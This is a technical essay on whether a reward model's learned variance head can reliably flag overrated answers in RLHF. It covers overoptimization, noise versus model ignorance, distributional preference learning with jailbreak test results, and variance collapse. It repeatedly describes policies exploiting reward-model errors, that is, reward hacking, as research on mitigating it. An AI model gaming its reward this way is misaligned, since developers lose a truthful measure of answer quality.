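# Can the Learned Variance of a Reward Model Be Trusted Under Optimization Pressure?

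## Reward models, variance outputs and the argument for penalizing variance

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers train it on judgments, by people or by other AI systems, about which answers are better. They then use its scores to train a second network, called the policy, which is the language model that produces the answers. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A known weakness is that the scores are estimates, and a policy trained to raise its scores drifts towards answers that the reward model scores too highly.

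One proposed remedy gives the reward model a second output, a variance, which should be large where the score is unreliable. Policy training then subtracts some multiple of the variance from the score, so that a high but doubtful score counts for less. The extra output adds only a few thousand weights to a network that may have billions. Whether the remedy works depends on what the variance measures and whether it still measures that after the policy has changed.

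### Learning a score from comparisons

Most preference data consist of comparisons. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Developers start with a language model already trained on example answers and sample two answers from it for each prompt. A judge picks the better answer, and the developers train the reward model on these choices.

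To get from marks to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The model then says

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the judge's choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer). The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

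The Bradley-Terry formula can also be derived by assuming that each answer has a score plus some random noise, and that the judge picks the answer with the higher total. The formula follows exactly if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, with the same spread for every answer. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that such a model can express disagreement among judges only by moving two scores closer together. It therefore can't distinguish a pair that splits the judges because both answers are equally dull from a pair that splits them because one answer is divisive.

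The network is usually a language model whose text-predicting layer has been replaced with a single linear layer, called the reward head. The reward head turns the network's last internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number.

### Optimizing against the score

In the reinforcement learning version, the policy produces several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Repeated thousands of times, this could carry the policy a long way from where it began. Developers therefore charge for distance. The standard KL-regularized objective is to maximize

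E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the reference policy it started from, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over the policy's own answers of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The coefficient β sets the price. This objective has an exact solution, which reinforcement learning approximates:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

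So if one answer scores β points more than another, the policy's odds of producing it rather than the other rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. With a small β, modest differences in score change the policy a lot.

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, without training the policy. This also shifts the distribution of answers away from the reference policy. A standard formula gives the shift as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 0.6 for N = 4, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. Optimization pressure is how strongly answers are selected for high reward, and raising N, lowering β or training for more steps all increase it.

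### Overoptimization

Measuring how true quality changes as optimization pressure rises is expensive with human judges, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

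The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a while and then fell. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score over the starting policy was d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results of runs with N up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the gain was d(a − b·log d). In their runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not increase the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though they warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

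The same thing happens with newer models. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, and measured how often a stronger judge preferred the policy's answer to a human-written one. Ordinary reinforcement learning against a learned reward model lowered the smaller policy's win rate from 37.8% to 26.9% and the larger policy's from 47.9% to 42.3%. On a summarization task the same method greatly raised win rates (from 35.6% to 89.9% for the larger policy), so the procedure risks a decline but does not always cause one. But in a summarization run that they tracked closely, the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of around 100 and then collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising. Over the same stretch, the proxy's accuracy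 at ranking the policy's current answers fell towards 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

Errors in a proxy's scores do not by themselves make the true reward fall under optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is unchanged, so selecting on the proxy does no harm. Gao and colleagues work out the case in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, with both the true reward and the noise normally distributed. A fixed share of any apparent gain is then real, namely Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, that share is half. The true reward therefore rises less than the proxy, but it still rises. It can fall only if the errors are of some other kind, concentrated on the answers that optimization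 favours.

An obvious source of such errors is that the reward model was trained on answers from the starting policy. As Wolf and colleagues explain, optimization moves the policy towards different answers, so the reward model ends up scoring text unlike anything in its training data. These are called out-of-distribution answers, and their scores were never checked during training.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best achievable gain grew like the square root of the logarithm of that number. Each equal improvement therefore requires multiplying the data by a larger factor than the one before. Collecting fresh comparisons on the new policy's answers and retraining also helps, but in experiments by Wolf and colleagues a small amount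 of overoptimization remained after four rounds. There is still a need for a way to tell which individual answers' scores can be trusted.

### A second output for the variance

A variance head is one way to estimate a reward's uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) attaches one to the reward model's last internal representation. For each quality it rates, the head outputs a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation σ. Using the logarithm keeps σ positive. Together, μ and σ define a normal distribution. The mean serves as the reward, and the variance σ² serves as a measure of its uncertainty.

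Lou and colleagues trained on data that contain numerical ratings of single answers, for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. With a rating z to aim at, one can train both outputs together by maximum likelihood, that is, by making the observed ratings as probable as possible under the predicted distributions. The loss for one rating is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, or Gaussian NLL. Leaving out a constant, it is

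½ log σ² + (z − μ)² / (2σ²)

Increasing σ² raises the first term of the loss and reduces the effect of the squared error in the second. If the prediction misses the rating by 2 points, the loss is 2.0 at a variance of 1, about 1.19 at a variance of 4, and about 1.51 at a variance of 16. The loss for this rating is lowest at a variance of exactly 4, the square of the miss. If many ratings share the same prediction, their total loss is lowest when the variance equals the average of their squared misses.

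The training data contain ratings but no labels for the variance, so the network learns to predict it from the size of its own errors on those ratings. When the data contain only comparisons, developers keep the two outputs but change the loss. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) average the Bradley-Terry probability over the two answers' reward distributions, and again choose the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

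### The penalized reward

With a mean and a variance in hand, one can replace the ordinary reward in either kind of optimization by a penalized reward:

r̃(x, y) = μ(x, y) − λ · σ²(x, y)

The coefficient λ sets the size of the penalty for uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used a rule of this form with several reward models, taking the spread of their scores as the variance. Some versions instead subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, which is the same as rewarding a low quantile of the predicted distribution. For instance, subtracting 1.28 standard deviations gives the value that the reward should exceed 90% of the time. Lou and colleagues penalize only answers whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

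A made-up example shows the effect. Answer A is long and full of citations, and answer B is short and plain.

| Answer | Mean μ | Variance σ² | Penalized reward, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.275 |

A scores 0.6 higher than B on the mean alone, but B scores 0.275 higher once the penalty is applied. The order flips when λ exceeds about 0.17. The penalty has a more gradual effect in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N, because the policy keeps some probability on both answers. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 2, A ends up about 1.35 times as likely as B under the ordinary reward and about 0.87 times as likely under the penalized reward.

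Why subtract the variance, and why that much? Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the rule from a worst case. Imagine an adversary who may replace the predicted reward distribution for an answer with a less favourable one, but who pays β times the KL divergence between the two. Work out the expected reward after the adversary's best move, payment included, and the result is −β · log E[exp(−r/β)]. For a normal distribution this comes to exactly

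μ − σ² / (2β)

which is the penalized reward with λ = 1/(2β). The example above, with β = 2 and λ = 0.25, follows this rule. The derivation borrows β from the KL-regularized objective for simplicity, and Hahami and colleagues note that the two coefficients play different roles and could differ.

They also show that a different starting point reverses the sign. If high reward is treated as evidence that an answer is the right one, averaging over the uncertainty by Bayes' rule gives a reward of μ + σ²/(2β), which includes a bonus for uncertainty. The minus sign therefore comes from a decision to guard against the reward model's errors, not from probability theory alone.

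The noise formula of Gao and colleagues gives a simpler argument for penalizing variance. Suppose true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1, and the two means in the table are noisy measurements with the error variances listed there. The best guess at A's true reward is then 3.0 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6, and at B's, 2.4 × 1/(1 + 0.5) = 1.6, so B again ranks higher. This formula divides the score instead of subtracting from it, but like the penalty, it discounts a high score more when the error variance is larger. The calculation requires the variance of the score's error, however, and the variance head outputs whatever it learned from training on the likelihood, which may be different.

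### The argument in five premises

Advocates of the penalty argue that subtracting the learned variance steers a policy away from answers the reward model overrates. For a single reward model with a variance head, this argument needs five premises.

1. The quantity the head learns measures the risk that the mean reward is wrong. The Gaussian NLL fits the spread of labels around the predicted mean, and the penalty needs the chance that the mean itself is off. Those labels can scatter because judges disagree (aleatoric uncertainty), while a mean can be off because the model lacks knowledge, a shortfall which, as Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, more data can reduce (epistemic uncertainty). Lou and colleagues grant that the two are hard to separate, and hold that a high value of either marks a score as unreliable. Hahami and colleagues make the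 penalty's usefulness conditional on the variance tracking the epistemic kind.

2. Training recovers that quantity on the training data. The loss has its minimum at the right variance when the mean is right and labels are plentiful. A real network learns both outputs at once, by many small adjustments, from a limited number of labels per answer (often one). The premise is that it nevertheless arrives at variances that match the errors it makes on new examples from the same source.

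3. The variance rises on unfamiliar answers. Optimization carries the policy towards text that the training data do not cover, so the penalty has to bite there if it is to bite anywhere useful. The loss contains no term for answers outside the data. What the head outputs for them depends on how the network generalizes, and the premise is that it generalizes towards larger values.

4. Preference labels contain enough information to determine the variance. A rating is a number, and its distance from the prediction can be squared. A comparison records only which answer won. From many such records training must work out two numbers for every answer, and the premise is that only one assignment of means and variances fits them, or at least that all the assignments that fit lead to the same penalized choices.

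5. The variance stays informative on answers an optimizer has selected. An answer can reach the top of the penalized ranking through a high mean or through a low variance, and either number may be in error. Let the signed error be the predicted reward minus the true reward, positive when the reward model overrates an answer. The premise is that among the winners, and not merely among answers drawn at random, a larger variance still goes with a larger signed error.

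## Noise in human judgments and ignorance in the model

The first premise is that the variance head learns how likely the mean reward is to be wrong. But there are two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates them with the example of someone who knows no Swahili and may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a coin will land on heads or tails. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary can resolve it, while uncertainty about the coin flip is aleatoric because nothing comparable can.

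### What the Gaussian NLL measures

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, give definitions precise enough to calculate with. Take one answer to one prompt and imagine asking a great many judges to rate it. Let m be their average rating and s² the variance of their ratings around m. Under squared error, m is the best single prediction anyone could make, and its expected squared error is s². This is the aleatoric uncertainty. A reward model that predicts μ instead of m has an expected squared error of

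E[(z − μ)²] = s² + (μ − m)²

where z is the rating of a randomly chosen judge. The extra term, (μ − m)², is the epistemic uncertainty. It can be large because the network cannot represent the right function, or because limited data and training time kept the network from the best function it can represent. For a developer who wants answers with a high average rating, this is the term to worry about.

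For a fixed prediction, the Gaussian NLL is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared miss, which over all these judges is the sum above. Writing v for the predicted variance, the minimum is at

v = s² + (μ − m)²

The loss pushes the predicted variance towards the expected squared difference between the judges' scores and the predicted mean. This equals the variance of the scores plus the squared error in the predicted mean. If the judges' scores average 3 with a variance of 1 and the model predicts a mean of 5, the best predicted variance is 1 + (5 − 3)² = 5.

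The variance v includes the misfit between μ and m, which seems to support the premise, but training can remove this misfit because it adjusts μ as well as v. With enough data and a flexible enough network, μ reaches m, the misfit disappears and v settles at s². A perfectly trained variance head therefore outputs only the variance of the label noise.

With imperfect training, the predicted variance mixes noise in the data with the model's ignorance. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) notes that current methods of this kind combine the two. In an extreme case, the engineering paper *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) assumes that its data contain no noise, so it attributes the variance learned with this kind of loss mainly to model misspecification, though it still calls that variance aleatoric.

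A developer could rely on the misfit part of the mixture only to a limited extent, because the labels that would train the variance head to reflect a misfit also correct the mean. If many training ratings showed that the model overrates a certain kind of answer by 2 points, training would lower μ for those answers. The remaining misfit is the error that the network could not remove on answers resembling its training data.

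### Why this is not uncertainty about the mean

Suppose 1,000 judges rate an answer and their ratings have a variance of 4. The average of those ratings has an error variance of 4/1,000 = 0.004, so it estimates m to within about 0.06 points. The variance head should still output 4. Suppose two judges rate another answer and both give it a 4. A variance near zero fits those two ratings best, though the average over all judges could easily be 3.

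The two quantities are connected, and this connection is the best argument for the premise. The average of n independent ratings with standard deviation s has a typical error of s/√n. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this in *DARC* to argue that answers people disagree about are harder to verify, because it takes more ratings to estimate their average accurately. But the variance head estimates only s. As optimization moves the policy away from the training data, the larger change is in n, the number of relevant labels, which falls towards zero.

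Most designers of variance heads don't describe them as measuring error in the mean. Lou and colleagues call the head's output aleatoric uncertainty and measure epistemic uncertainty separately, as the disagreement among three such reward models. Fang and colleagues treat the learned variance as disagreement among annotators. Someone who uses the learned variance to guard against the reward model's own mistakes is assuming the first premise.

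### Four answers

An invented example shows how much this matters. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and the penalty coefficient λ is 0.25.

| Answer | True average m | Predicted mean μ | Ideal variance head | Ideal epistemic estimate | μ minus variance penalty | μ minus epistemic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, judges agree | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 3.975 | 4 |
| Familiar, judges split | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
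| Strange, scored correctly | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.975 | 2.875 |
| Strange, overrated | 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.975 | 2.875 |

The first answer might be a correct solution to a simple sum. The second might refuse a borderline request, with half the judges rating the refusal 5 and half rating it 1. The third might make a sound argument in an unusual format. The fourth, which the penalty is meant to catch, repeats a phrase that the reward model happens to score highly, but any judge who read the answer would call it bad.

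An ideal variance head outputs the true label noise s² for every answer. Judges would agree that the fourth answer is bad, so its label noise is tiny, and the ideal head gives it the same penalty as the correct sum. The head heavily penalizes the second answer, even though its mean is exactly right.

The squared errors of the two strange answers are 0 and 9, but without labels for answers of this sort, no method can tell which answer has which error. If the two kinds are equally common, the best epistemic estimate for each is the average, 4.5. An ideal epistemic penalty therefore demotes a good answer along with the overrated one. This is a real drawback, though the penalty at least falls on answers about which the reward model lacks information.

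Whether actual variance heads give strange answers a large variance anyway is a matter for the third premise.

### Distributional preference learning

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses hidden context to explain variance across judges. Hidden context is anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or the instructions the judge was following. Two judges in different contexts can choose opposite answers from the same pair, which looks like a contradiction in the training data.

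Standard Bradley-Terry training resolves such contradictions without showing them in its output. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. Their alternative, distributional preference learning (DPL), predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and another outputs probabilities for a fixed list of possible scores. Both learn from comparisons by maximum likelihood. They state that DPL does not model uncertainty from limited data. Even with infinite data, the distributions would stay wide wherever hidden context matters.

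To detect hidden context in a dataset, they calculate

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²)

The measure r² is the share of the variation in scores that the reward model's input explains. HH-RLHF is a set of conversations in which judges compared half the answer pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. With the mean-and-variance version of the reward model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half and 0.77 on the harmlessness half, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The learned variance reflected the conflict between the two sets of instructions even though the reward model never received a label for which set applied.

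They then tested jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they compared a safe response with a jailbroken one and counted how often the reward model scored the jailbroken one higher. The risk-averse variants rank responses by the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution, which for a normal distribution is μ − 2.33σ. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model agrees with human judges on ordinary prompts.

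| Reward model | Training data | Prefers jailbroken response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, by mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, by mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
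| Categorical DPL, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Risk aversion clearly helps. For the version with a variance head, it lowers the rate by about 10 points compared with using that version's mean alone, but by only about 5 points compared with the standard model, because that mean was worse than the standard model's. The experiment scored fixed pairs of responses and did not train a policy against the penalized reward.

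More importantly for the first premise, the penalty works here because the training labels conflict. Judges looking for helpfulness liked answers of this type, while judges looking for harmlessness disliked them. These answers belong in the second row of the earlier table, which covers familiar answers that split the judges. The result is good evidence for penalizing disagreement when disagreement signals danger, but it provides little evidence about strange answers that everyone would reject.

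Even disagreement is hard to measure with a learned variance. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained variance heads with the same loss on two datasets that have several annotators per pair, then tested whether the outputs could identify the pairs annotators disagreed on. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair with disagreement ranks above a randomly chosen pair with agreement, so guessing gives 0.5. The heads scored 0.549 and 0.573. A version trained on finer labels, which record ties and strength of preference, scored 0.615 and 0.582.

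### Good but contested answers

If the variance mostly reflects disagreement, penalizing it will suppress answers that are good but contested, and there could be many of these. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In samples of the disagreements that they examined by hand, differing tastes about length played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more generally that a reward model should represent differences between people rather than average them away as noise.

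Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the objection with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. It could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families, but most of its users are well off and would rather read about something else. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that mentioning the grant is worth 5 points to each of the 20% of students with low incomes and −0.5 to each of the other 80%, while leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. Mentioning it has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 4.84. With λ = 0.25, its penalized reward is −0.61, so the chatbot leaves the grant out, even though the mean correctly favoured mentioning it.

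Whether a variance penalty protects a minority's preferences or suppresses them can also depend on where one puts the zero point of each group's scale. In the example, if every student's preferences stay the same but low-income students score the omission at −5 and the mention at 0, the omission becomes the divisive choice and the penalty favours mentioning the grant.

A developer who wants to protect minorities has more direct tools than variance, which doesn't show who dissents or whether the outliers love or hate the answer. For example, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes work that trains a separate reward model for each cluster of people and maximizes the reward of the worst-off cluster.

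But risk aversion is sometimes what a developer wants. Some developers would want a chatbot to refuse a request if any user thinks complying is unsafe, a policy Zhang and colleagues mention, and the jailbreak experiment shows how a variance could serve that purpose. Caution also doesn't always lower the average rating. Zou and colleagues generated several candidate answers per prompt and, among those near the top on a risk-adjusted score, chose the one whose scores were least spread out. On the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement, this raised the average human rating from 7.62 to 8.34 compared with choosing the answer with the highest predicted mean, and reduced the spread of ratings from 1.00 to 0.65. Often there is a less divisive answer that is just as good, but not in the Pell Grant case, where the information itself divides people.

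With a single variance and a single λ, a developer has to decide how much weight to give dissenters and how far to trust a score at the same time. The first is a decision about values, and the second depends on what the reward model has learned. *PRISM* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate them by predicting a mixture of normal distributions. Different components are supposed to capture conflicting preferences, and the variance within each to capture the model's uncertainty. The paper reports better accuracy than scalar reward models and less reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

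### Trouble with the distinction itself

Several authors reject the clear distinction between noise and ignorance that the argument has relied on so far. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict even a coin flip better than chance, so the distinction is unambiguous only within a chosen model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman similarly note that adding an input feature can make apparent randomness predictable. In the Pell Grant example, the disagreement is noise to a reward model that reads only the prompt and the answer. If the model is also given the student's family income, it can learn to predict most of that disagreement.

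Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and argue that researchers use these two words for too many different quantities. They propose starting from a decision and its loss, and defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available choice. For predicting a number under squared error, that is the variance. Choosing an answer for a user is a different decision, and the relevant loss depends on the goal. Disagreement among judges adds nothing in itself to the loss if the goal is the highest average rating, but it adds a lot if the goal is to avoid upsetting anyone.

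The criticism most relevant to reward models concerns the idea that more data removes epistemic uncertainty. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) popularized this idea by defining epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition conflicts with the field's standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. The proof uses an example with two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At input 0, the labels are fair coin flips, unrelated to the hidden bit. At input 1, the label equals the hidden bit. All the training data come from input 0, and the task is to predict the label at input 1.

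A single label from input 1 removes the uncertainty completely, so it is epistemic, but even a million training examples from other inputs don't reduce it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from elsewhere can remove. If a small fraction of the training data comes from the inputs that matter, the number of examples needed to reduce the second part grows roughly as one over that fraction.

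The strange answers in the table correspond to Young's input 1. More comparisons between the starting policy's answers could reduce the reward model's errors on familiar text but still leave the overrated answer with a score of 4. Correcting that score requires labels on the kind of answers the optimized policy produces, and the variance head has no more of those labels to learn from than the mean head does.

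## Why the predicted variance can shrink towards zero

The second premise is that training recovers the right variance for answers that resemble the training data. This fails most clearly when a network is flexible enough to fit its training labels almost exactly. In this failure, called variance collapse, the training errors nearly vanish and the predicted variance shrinks with them, while the errors on new answers stay large.

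### How the loss falls without limit

Suppose a reward model's prediction misses a training rating by 0.01. The Gaussian NLL for that rating is lowest at a standard deviation of 0.01, where it equals log 0.01 + ½, or about −4.1. Now suppose the model misses the rating of a similar new answer by 0.5, and the variance head again outputs a standard deviation of 0.01. The loss on the new answer is

log 0.01 + 0.5² / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ −4.6 + 1,250 ≈ 1,245

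At a standard deviation of 0.5 it would have been about −0.19. The predicted variance is too small by a factor of 2,500.

Fitting the training rating ten times more closely would lower the best possible training loss by another 2.3, and the loss can keep falling this way without limit. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the network fits even one rating perfectly, shrinking the variance for that rating to zero sends the total loss to minus infinity, however badly the network fits the rest. Maximum likelihood therefore has no best solution for a sufficiently flexible network.

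Having the head output log σ, as Lou and colleagues do, doesn't prevent the predicted variance from shrinking towards zero. For a perfectly fitted rating the loss is just log σ, so lowering log σ by 1 lowers the loss by 1, however small σ already is.

A milder version of the problem appears well before the fit is perfect. In ordinary linear regression with p weights, n ratings and label noise of variance s², the average squared error is s²(1 − p/n) on the training ratings and s²(1 + p/n) on new ratings of the same answers. With half as many weights as ratings, the variance that best fits the training errors is a third of the variance that best fits the errors on new ratings.

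The problem is worse when each answer in the reward data has only one rating. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) note in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* that one observation can't determine both a mean and a variance. The best-fitting mean is the observation itself, which leaves no error to estimate a variance from. A network can estimate the variance only by treating similar answers alike, so that several ratings inform each prediction. Even so, when Detlefsen and colleagues fitted a network to 500 points scattered around a simple curve, its mean was almost perfect but its variance was much too small.

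### Collapse in deep networks

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, measured the damage in modern networks. They trained networks to predict a mean and a variance together on several tasks, including ten molecular properties, and computed the Gaussian NLL on test data. They then multiplied all of a network's predicted variances by one constant, chosen on held-out data (examples kept out of training), and recomputed the loss.

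| Task | Test loss after joint training | After rescaling the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital energy of a molecule (HOMO) | 281 | −1.94 |
| Internal energy of a molecule (U₀) | 28.5 | −2.93 |
| Age from a photograph of a face | 27.4 | 3.37 |
| House prices in California | 0.679 | 0.546 |
| Release year of a song | 3.43 | 3.38 |

A loss of 281 means the squared errors were on average more than 500 times the predicted variances. Nine of the ten molecular properties had losses above 25 before rescaling. Yet the mean predictions were about as accurate as those of networks trained on the mean alone, so a developer who checked only the accuracy of the scores wouldn't notice the problem.

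The rescaling worked because examples with larger errors tended to have larger variances. If every variance in the penalized reward, μ − λσ², is 500 times too small, multiplying λ by 500 restores the intended penalty. But a developer who takes λ from a formula such as 1/(2β) gets almost no penalty. In the earlier example, answer A led answer B by 0.6 points on the mean but lost that lead to the penalty. With both variances 500 times smaller, A keeps almost all of its lead.

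No choice of λ helps if the predicted variance also stops ranking inputs by their uncertainty. For U₀ and three related energies, the jointly trained networks predicted nearly the same variance for every molecule, and subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranking.

### Penalties on the mean and the variance

The usual way to stop a network from fitting its labels too closely is to penalize large weights. Wong-Toi and colleagues used one network for the mean, with weights θ, and another for the precision (one divided by the variance), with weights φ. They minimized

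ρ · NLL + (1 − ρ) · [γ‖θ‖² + (1 − γ)‖φ‖²]

where ρ sets how much the data count against the penalties, and γ sets how much of the total penalty falls on the mean. They found five regimes:

| Penalties | Predicted mean | Predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Both very strong | Flat | Constant |
| Strong on the mean, weaker on the precision | Flat | Absorbs the variation in the data |
| Very weak overall, or almost none on the mean | Passes through the labels | Near zero |
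| Weak overall, mostly on the mean | Smooth | Matches each individual training error |
| Balanced | Follows the trend | Follows the noise |

The third row is variance collapse. The fourth is a different kind of overfitting, in which the mean is reasonable but the predicted variance fits noise in the training labels.

Wong-Toi and colleagues trained small networks over a grid of penalties, six times per setting, on simulated curves and four standard regression datasets. The regimes were arranged the same way each time, but their boundaries differed between datasets. Some boundaries were so abrupt that, with weak penalties, a slight change could turn a flat mean with a large variance into a memorized mean with almost no variance. They also replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions, penalized the functions' slopes instead of weights, and solved for the best functions numerically.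 The same pattern emerged, so a particular network design does not cause it.

*On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) proves that penalizing the slope of only one of the two functions leaves the loss without a lower limit. The proof that a solution exists requires both penalties and an upper limit on the precision, which is equivalent to a lower limit on the variance. This limit is needed because a slope penalty does not stop the variance from being tiny everywhere.

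To find the balanced regime, the 2023 paper suggests searching only along the line ρ = 1 − γ. Testing ten values of each setting then requires training 10 models instead of 100. On data about the drag of yachts, the mean squared gap between predicted standard deviations and actual absolute errors was 0.01, compared with about 340 for a competing method. On a power-plant dataset, the two methods were about equal. On a house-price dataset with standardized targets, however, the chosen models had a mean squared error of 1.22, while always predicting the average would give about 1, so their mean predictions seem to have learned nothing useful.

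This remedy is hard to apply to reward models. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, argue that the mean and the variance need separate penalties, because one function may be much smoother than the other. But they observe that most modern networks output the variance alongside the mean from a shared network, which makes separate penalties difficult. A reward model with a variance head has this design. A developer can penalize the two heads separately, but nearly all the flexibility lies in the pretrained network they share, called the backbone. Even a search along one line requires training a model with billions of weights many times.

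### Priors and floors

A prior on the variance requires no such search if the developer already has a good idea of the right variance. *Variational Variance* (Stirn and Knowles, 2020) treats the precision for each input as unknown and gives it a prior, in the simplest case a Gamma distribution. The network also outputs a Gamma distribution for each input, and the loss penalizes its KL divergence from the prior.

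The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Take a Gamma prior with shape 1.5 and rate 0.5, for which the expected variance is 1. For a fixed mean, the best predicted variance is then

½ + ½ · (average squared training error)

which lies halfway between 1 and the training error. If the squared errors average 4, the prediction is 2.5. If the network has memorized the labels, it is 0.5. The variance can't collapse to zero, but more data won't make the 2.5 approach 4 either. In most Bayesian models the data eventually outweigh the prior. Here every rating brings another copy of the prior's charge, so, as Stirn and Knowles note, the balance never shifts.

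The prior also can't recover information that memorization has removed. A network that fits every training label would learn a variance of 0.5 for all of them, and subtracting the same penalty from every answer doesn't change their ranking.

In experiments on ten regression datasets, the choice of prior made a large difference. A mixture of Gamma distributions with trained parameters gave the highest held-out likelihood on five datasets, while the same kind of mixture with fixed parameters did so on none. A badly chosen prior can be worse than no prior. On a dataset about the energy use of buildings, the fixed mixture had an average log-likelihood of −4.52, compared with −0.48 for an ordinary network with no prior and 0.49 for the trained mixture.

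A variance floor is cruder and easier to apply, since the developer only has to set a minimum value. Nix and Weigend used one in the 1990s, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, when predicting the intensity of a laser. The recorded intensities were rounded and could be off by as much as 0.5, so Nix and Weigend set the minimum variance to 0.5², or 0.25.

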